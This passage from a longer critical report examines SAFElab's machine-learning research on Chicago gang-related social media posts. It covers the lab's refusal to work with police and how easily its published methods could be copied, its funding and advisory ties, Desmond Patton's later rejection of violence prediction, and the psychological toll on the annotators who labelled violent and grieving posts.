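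The argument holds only if the police can get the system. If they already monitor these accounts, a tool that corrects their misreadings could spare some teenagers an arrest. The harm from greater accuracy therefore depends mostly on who receives the flags and what they are allowed to do about them, which F1 doesn't measure.

### The refusal to work with police

Frey and colleagues decided to share their data and methods with community violence prevention organisations "as opposed to law enforcement agencies". They point to evidence that social media surveillance and stop and frisk bring people of colour into more contact with police and put more of them in prison. They also have a practical reason, since outreach workers need people to trust that talking to them won't lead to an arrest, and a lab that helped the police could lose these workers as partners. New Public's *Can Machine Learning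 Break the Cycle of Violence?*, an interview from Patton's time at Columbia, reports that the lab didn't partner with police in any way.

The refusal can deny the police the labelled data and the lab's help, but not the method. Both Chang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues put their code online, where anyone can download it. Chang and colleagues also printed the words their annotators most associated with aggression and loss, and they expect the approach to work for other gangs because it learns local language automatically. A police department could collect public posts, have its own officers label them and train a classifier without signing anything. Its labels would probably be worse because it would lack domain experts, but it could still use them.

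Other researchers can apply a published method to new groups of people. Murthy and colleagues, the Texas team that reused the labelled Barnes tweets, tested whether a classifier trained on one dead teenager's network could pick out people in another's. They suggest this would help find unknown communities affected by gang violence. They aim to offer help, but the groups they mention as already doing such work include schools that monitor gang-affiliated students' posts to plan security for events such as the prom.

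Keeping the code secret would have made it harder to copy, but also harder for outsiders to check. In this case the check came from Zhong, who had co-written the classifier and later exposed its reliance on the words "a" and "on". The need for local data probably slows imitators more than the lab's refusal does.

SAFElab has since given police a version of the method itself. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Young People Seem to Make Threats on Social Media* describes InterpretMe, a web app for teachers, journalists and law enforcement. Users upload a real post, find out about its writer, consider how a relative would see it, check for influences such as song lyrics and decide whether it may cause harm. The lab tested the training behind the app on 140 people, including 30 law enforcement officials, and bias scores fell in all three groups. The scores came from a survey taken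 straight after the training, so they can't show whether officers go on to treat teenagers differently.

The case for the app is that police already read these posts and misread many of them. This is reasonable, but it differs from sharing methods with community organisations instead of police. The lab also plans to add machine learning to the app, and according to the article, the Chicago model could be extended to other areas. Machine learning could prevent a wrongful arrest by flagging that a post quotes a song, but if it also flagged aggression, it would give officers what Frey and colleagues wanted to keep from them.

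### DARPA and Axon

The researchers accepted military funding but refused to share with police. The classifier that DARPA helped to fund appeared in the same year that Frey and colleagues explained this refusal. The classifier paper's acknowledgement doesn't mention what the agency wanted from the research.

Patton has also sat on the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police. Axon set up the council in 2022, the year members of its earlier AI ethics board resigned over a plan to arm drones with Tasers. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon then paused the drone programme, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the new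 council independent, but the council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year.

Patton doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he joined. He told New Public that the lab was looking for a "middle ground" between protecting young people and building tools that others could use against them, and advising a police supplier may be part of that search. An adviser can object to a product before the police use it. But Axon had already ignored one board, and a critic of digital policing gives the company credibility whether or not it takes his advice.

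### "The wrong direction"

In his March 2022 interview, Patton said that focusing on threats and aggression had been "the wrong thing to do" because it wasn't preventative. He argued that grief shows what people need, and that anger can be a normal part of it. In an interview after his move to Pennsylvania later that year, he went further, saying that using social media to predict violence had been a criminological project and "the wrong direction". He had once believed that good intentions would outweigh the damage. Then police became enthusiastic about his work, and at their conferences he found that people wanted to catch criminals and had little interest in prevention. He also objected that such tools follow Black and Latino boys for months or years but miss white mass murderers who post manifestos.

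Patton hasn't rejected the technology altogether. He still thinks that young people can die over what they post, and he wants researchers to take seriously the mothers who ask for surveillance tools. He objects partly to the labels. He told New Public that computer scientists needed simple yes-or-no categories, so posts about love, joy and relationships all went into "other". He has since called for abandoning systems that use only binary classifications on vulnerable topics.

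His recent work pays more attention to what those categories left out. Penn Today's *Developing new interventions to combat youth violence* (2025) describes him as using AI to study how young people talk online about gun violence, grief, joy and wellness. Moser (2025) reported on a "joy-informed framework" by Patton and his collaborators, who criticise technology companies for pursuing engagement without caring whether it comes from joy or distress. He has also commented on young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice. He planned to discuss his own mistakes in the Chicago research in a memoir, *Facing Gakirah*, which was forthcoming when he gave the interview at Pennsylvania and doesn't appear to have come out since.

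## The wellbeing of people who read violent and grieving posts

Many of the posts that the Chicago annotators read and labelled are about dead friends. Repeated exposure to other people's traumatic experiences can cause psychological harm, which researchers call vicarious trauma. Patton's lab has written very little about this risk to annotators, though it has written a good deal about how its work could harm the young people who wrote the posts.

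### What the annotators read

After their week of watching twenty users' accounts, the social work students labelled 100 practice posts. Each student then interpreted 100 tweets a week, according to Frey and colleagues. If these resembled the posts that Chang and colleagues used, about seven would be aggressive and 15 would express loss. The students also had to research the background of every post, which in the AIES paper's version of the procedure includes reading the writer's last twenty posts. A week's labelling could therefore involve up to 2,000 further posts, if each tweet came from a different writer.

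The domain experts in the 2019 study worked much faster. They labeled 1,851 image posts, 164 of which showed a handgun, in about 48 hours. Patton and colleagues say they could do this because they knew the language and the content so well. At 100 posts a week, the same set would take more than four months. Even working all 48 hours without sleep, an expert would have had to label about 39 posts an hour.

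The experts also saw more in the posts than a count of them would show. One picture showed hand-drawn faces, and the experts immediately recognised each as a well-known local rapper who had died violently. One expert identified a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home. A student could label the same pictures without learning that anyone in them was dead or in jail. The experts also found aggression in more than three times as many posts as the students did, so the same dataset was probably more threatening to the experts.

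The earlier pair of experts, who worked with Frey and colleagues, were two young men who had left gangs and were rebuilding their lives. One had recently moved to another community. Both had just completed a programme meant to keep people out of gangs and prison, and their new job was to interpret gang members' posts on a tablet. They started with 185 tweets, then labelled random samples and settled the students' disagreements. Frey and colleagues mention, as a limitation of the labels, that prior trauma may affect how someone interprets a post, but such trauma is also a reason to worry about the labellers themselves.

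### What the lab provides

The lab's documents describe several kinds of contact and supervision. Some of these could help a distressed reader, but the documents give other reasons for all of them.

| Measure | Purpose | Possible effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Group meeting after the week of watching accounts | To point out context the students missed | A chance to talk about what they saw |
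| An expert annotator who reviews practice labels | To correct misreadings | Regular contact with someone experienced |
| Two students for every post | To check the labels | Somebody else has read the same thing |
| Labelling in a private setting | To protect users' anonymity | Isolation |
| Weekly conversations on ethics | To deal with ethical issues that anyone raises | Time to mention distress, if someone is willing to |
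| Formal, paid work for domain experts | To obtain and recognise their knowledge | Income, but no help with distress |

SAFElab's guidelines contain no clause on psychological support. The two papers that describe the annotators' work in the most detail don't mention counselling, a limit on hours or a right to skip a post.

The lab may have provided support without writing about it. A researcher with a doctorate in clinical psychology trained and interviewed the 2019 experts, and a social worker with eight years' experience in youth development trained the earlier pair. Both trainers were well placed to notice if someone was struggling, but the papers only describe them teaching the task and drawing out what the experts knew. Informal support also depends on who is in charge, and a new annotator has no way of knowing what to ask for.

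### Patton on burnout and support

Patton went into research partly to avoid this kind of strain. In his March 2022 interview, he said he had realised he "wasn't a clinical person" because he would take on his clients' emotions, so he decided to do a doctorate instead. He has studied Gakirah Barnes's posts since 2014.

By 2024 he was speaking publicly about how the work had affected him. He told a lecture audience that he had been looking at pain and trauma for over a decade and that "it came to a halt for me". The University of Pennsylvania's *Can Technology Spark Joy and Imagination*, which reports the lecture, calls this burnout. In an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, he said that he had spent his career on the "deepest, darkest, hardest part". The work had got him tenure, but he had come to feel he needed more joy in his own life.

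He also worried about the people Barnes left behind. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Desmond Patton and the Science of Being Human* reports that he had published several papers about her before he spoke to her family. When he had to call her mother for his memoir, he was terrified that she would hate him and the work. Over several video calls during the pandemic, he learned that she thought the work was important.

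Most of the remedies Patton recommends are personal. He told Navaroli about his "joy plan", which involves being honest about what brings him joy, sharing it with friends and setting boundaries to protect it. On hard days he adds pleasant things to his schedule. On the day he lost two National Science Foundation grants, for example, he talked with a friend in the morning and had dinner with an old classmate in the evening. The advice is sensible, but a student with 100 tweets to label by the end of the week has less freedom to set boundaries than a professor who can turn down invitations.

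In the interview he gave after moving to Pennsylvania, Patton told prospective students that the work is hard because of what researchers have to look at, and advised them to put themselves in places where they can get the support they need. This is his most direct remark on the subject, and it leaves students to find that support themselves.

Patton set a higher standard in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Lessons in Joy and Care* (2025). He said a caring institution puts psychological safety first and treats care as "a collective responsibility rather than an individual burden". He also suggested making staff wellbeing a performance metric. He was talking about institutions in general, but the standard also applies to a research lab, and SAFElab's published guidelines don't meet it.

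Patton also recommends slowing down for a different reason, which is to protect the people in a story. In *Slow Down, Listen, Disrupt Bias, Repeat with Dr. Desmond Upton Patton*, a 2025 podcast from When Bearing Witness, he advises storytellers to pause and ask what they don't know and whether they are the right person to tell the story. Slowing down in this way doesn't give annotators a rest, because they spend longer on each post and learn more about the person who wrote it.

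### Two studies of research assistants

SAFElab doesn't appear to have published anything on how its annotators coped, so the best evidence comes from similar projects. For *Research assistant perspectives on strategies* (2025), Paruk, Rhode and colleagues surveyed 27 assistants who had extracted information about firearm violence from court records. Seven of them (26%) had no reliable emotional support outside the team. In Rutgers School of Public Health's *Understanding Vicarious Trauma in Research Assistant Roles*, Paruk explains that some were reading about suicide and partner abuse for the first time, and that many were living away from home.

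Short breaks were the most common way of coping. Eighty-nine per cent of the assistants took them, and 83 per cent of those found them helpful. Only 41 per cent talked informally with other assistants, but 91 per cent of those found it helpful. These percentages are consistent with 20 of 24 people finding breaks helpful and ten of 11 finding talking helpful. One fewer favourable answer among the 11 would have lowered the 91 per cent to 82, so the survey can't show that talking works better than breaks. It also relied on the assistants' own opinions of what helped. Still, both measures are easy to arrange, and most of the assistants hadn't tried talking to each other.

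Razi, Seberger and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Trauma-Informed Research Practices with Youth in HCI*, studied work closer to SAFElab's. People aged 13 to 21 had donated their private Instagram messages, and undergraduate assistants labelled them for risks such as sexual approaches and harassment. The researchers interviewed 12 of the assistants. Seven were surprised by how often young people ran into such risks, four said some of the material made them uncomfortable, and two said it made them sad. The feelings mostly passed quickly. One assistant said the worst messages stayed in mind for about ten minutes.

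Razi and colleagues found no evidence that the work had traumatised anyone, but the assistants had volunteered for the task and were talking to members of the project that supervised them. Razi and colleagues also note that people in technical fields may feel pressure to hide their emotions. In an earlier study they cite, eight assistants who worked on clinical notes about self-harm and suicide attempts felt unprepared for the detail, became drawn into individual stories and grew exhausted as the months went on. SAFElab's students seem closer to these eight assistants, since their training requires them to follow particular people and learn about their lives.

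Half of the 12 assistants stressed how much the team's support had mattered. The project had given them training workshops, weekly group discussions, advice to take breaks and a list of helplines. They wanted supervisors to keep reassuring them that they could take breaks, and to reassign a person's messages if they became too much. Razi and colleagues also propose a consent form for researchers that would explain the possible harms before they agree to the work. SAFElab could adopt all of this without changing how it labels posts.

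Other things that helped the assistants would be harder to transfer. One assistant dealt with graphic images by going through those conversations faster. An annotator using CASM can't do that without skipping the research the method is meant to ensure. The assistants also valued reminders of the project's larger purpose. But Patton said on the 2025 podcast that his lab never went ahead with its tool for outreach workers, because it might have led to more surveillance of Black communities. That was probably the right decision, but the students had read the posts partly to build that tool.

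According to Razi and colleagues, most of the assistants' bad feelings came from being unable to help the people whose messages they were reading. The Chicago annotators couldn't help either, often because the posts were months old. Razi's assistants at least had instructions for reporting imminent danger, which SAFElab's guidelines lack. Because the lab doesn't want to involve the police, it would need an agreement with an outreach organisation that could act on a warning, and annotators would need to know whom to call.

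### Labelling alone or leaving it to a model

SAFElab's students label posts in private to protect the users' anonymity, and under the lab's guidelines only the research team has access to the data. Describing a post in detail to a flatmate or a parent would go against the spirit of both rules. Even a student with a supportive family should therefore discuss exactly what was upsetting only with the team.

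Two students read every post, so they could talk to each other without revealing anything to an outsider. They would have to wait until both had submitted their labels, because otherwise their agreement would be meaningless as a check. They could discuss anything else with a counsellor who has a professional duty of confidentiality. Giving a troubling account to another annotator would let one more person read that user's posts, but that seems minor compared with keeping someone on material that is harming them.

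Another option is to have people read less. In an interview published by the University of Ottawa, a researcher who studies abusive tweets about journalists says the team is developing a machine learning model partly to "minimize the emotional tax" on its members. The team still reads samples by hand. In Chicago, too, people had to label thousands of posts before a classifier could replace any of the reading.

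A classifier can also shift the burden of reading violent posts to someone else and concentrate it. About 7 per cent of Chang and colleagues' labelled posts were aggressive, compared with 38 per cent of those their classifier flagged. An outreach worker who used it would read fewer posts, but a much larger share of them would be aggressive. The 2019 proposal to predict which images students would misread and send only those to domain experts would have the same effect. Experts and students disagreed about aggression in 19 per cent of all the image posts but in about 44 per cent of those with a handgun, so a larger share of the images sent to experts would show handguns.

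Newer language models need far fewer labelled examples, so they could spare people more of the reading. But relying on them would lose the local knowledge that Patton built his method around, and someone would still have to check, for example, whether a model had correctly identified the faces in a drawing as those of dead men. On the 2025 podcast, Patton suggested studying how language develops in simulated environments without real people. This would protect users and might be easier on annotators, but only someone who knew the real conflicts could judge whether a simulation resembled them.

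### Experts who have lived with violence

Frey and colleagues' partner organisation chose the two experts for their willingness to take part and for their past gang involvement and exposure to violence, which also put them at risk. Feuston, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Researcher Wellbeing and Best Practices in Emotionally Demanding Research*, include prior personal trauma among the sensitive topics that can make research emotionally demanding. Razi and colleagues expect their assistants would have reacted worse if the messages had resembled their own experiences. They didn't test this, but the National Elf Service's *Supporting female violence researchers who experience vicarious trauma* describes a study in which violence researchers linked their secondary trauma to abuse they had suffered.

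The experts also had more at stake in each label than the students did, since someone they knew could die if they missed a threat.

On the other hand, these posts were already part of the experts' lives. They used social media to keep up with their peers, and one of the 2019 pair was an outreach worker whose job was dealing with such conflicts. The research may have added little to what they already saw, and it paid them. Patton believes people should be paid for their insights, and his concern with work is personal. His father spent most of Patton's life in prison and died within about six months of getting out, which Patton puts down to a lack of support, especially job opportunities. Turning experts away for their own protection would cost them the income and leave the labelling to students who mistake song lyrics for threats.

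Hiring them moves some of the burden onto people whom violence has already harmed, and pay alone doesn't make that fair. They should know beforehand what they will see, and be able to stop without losing the job. They should also be free to skip posts about people they knew, even though those are the posts they understand best and the lab most needs them to read.
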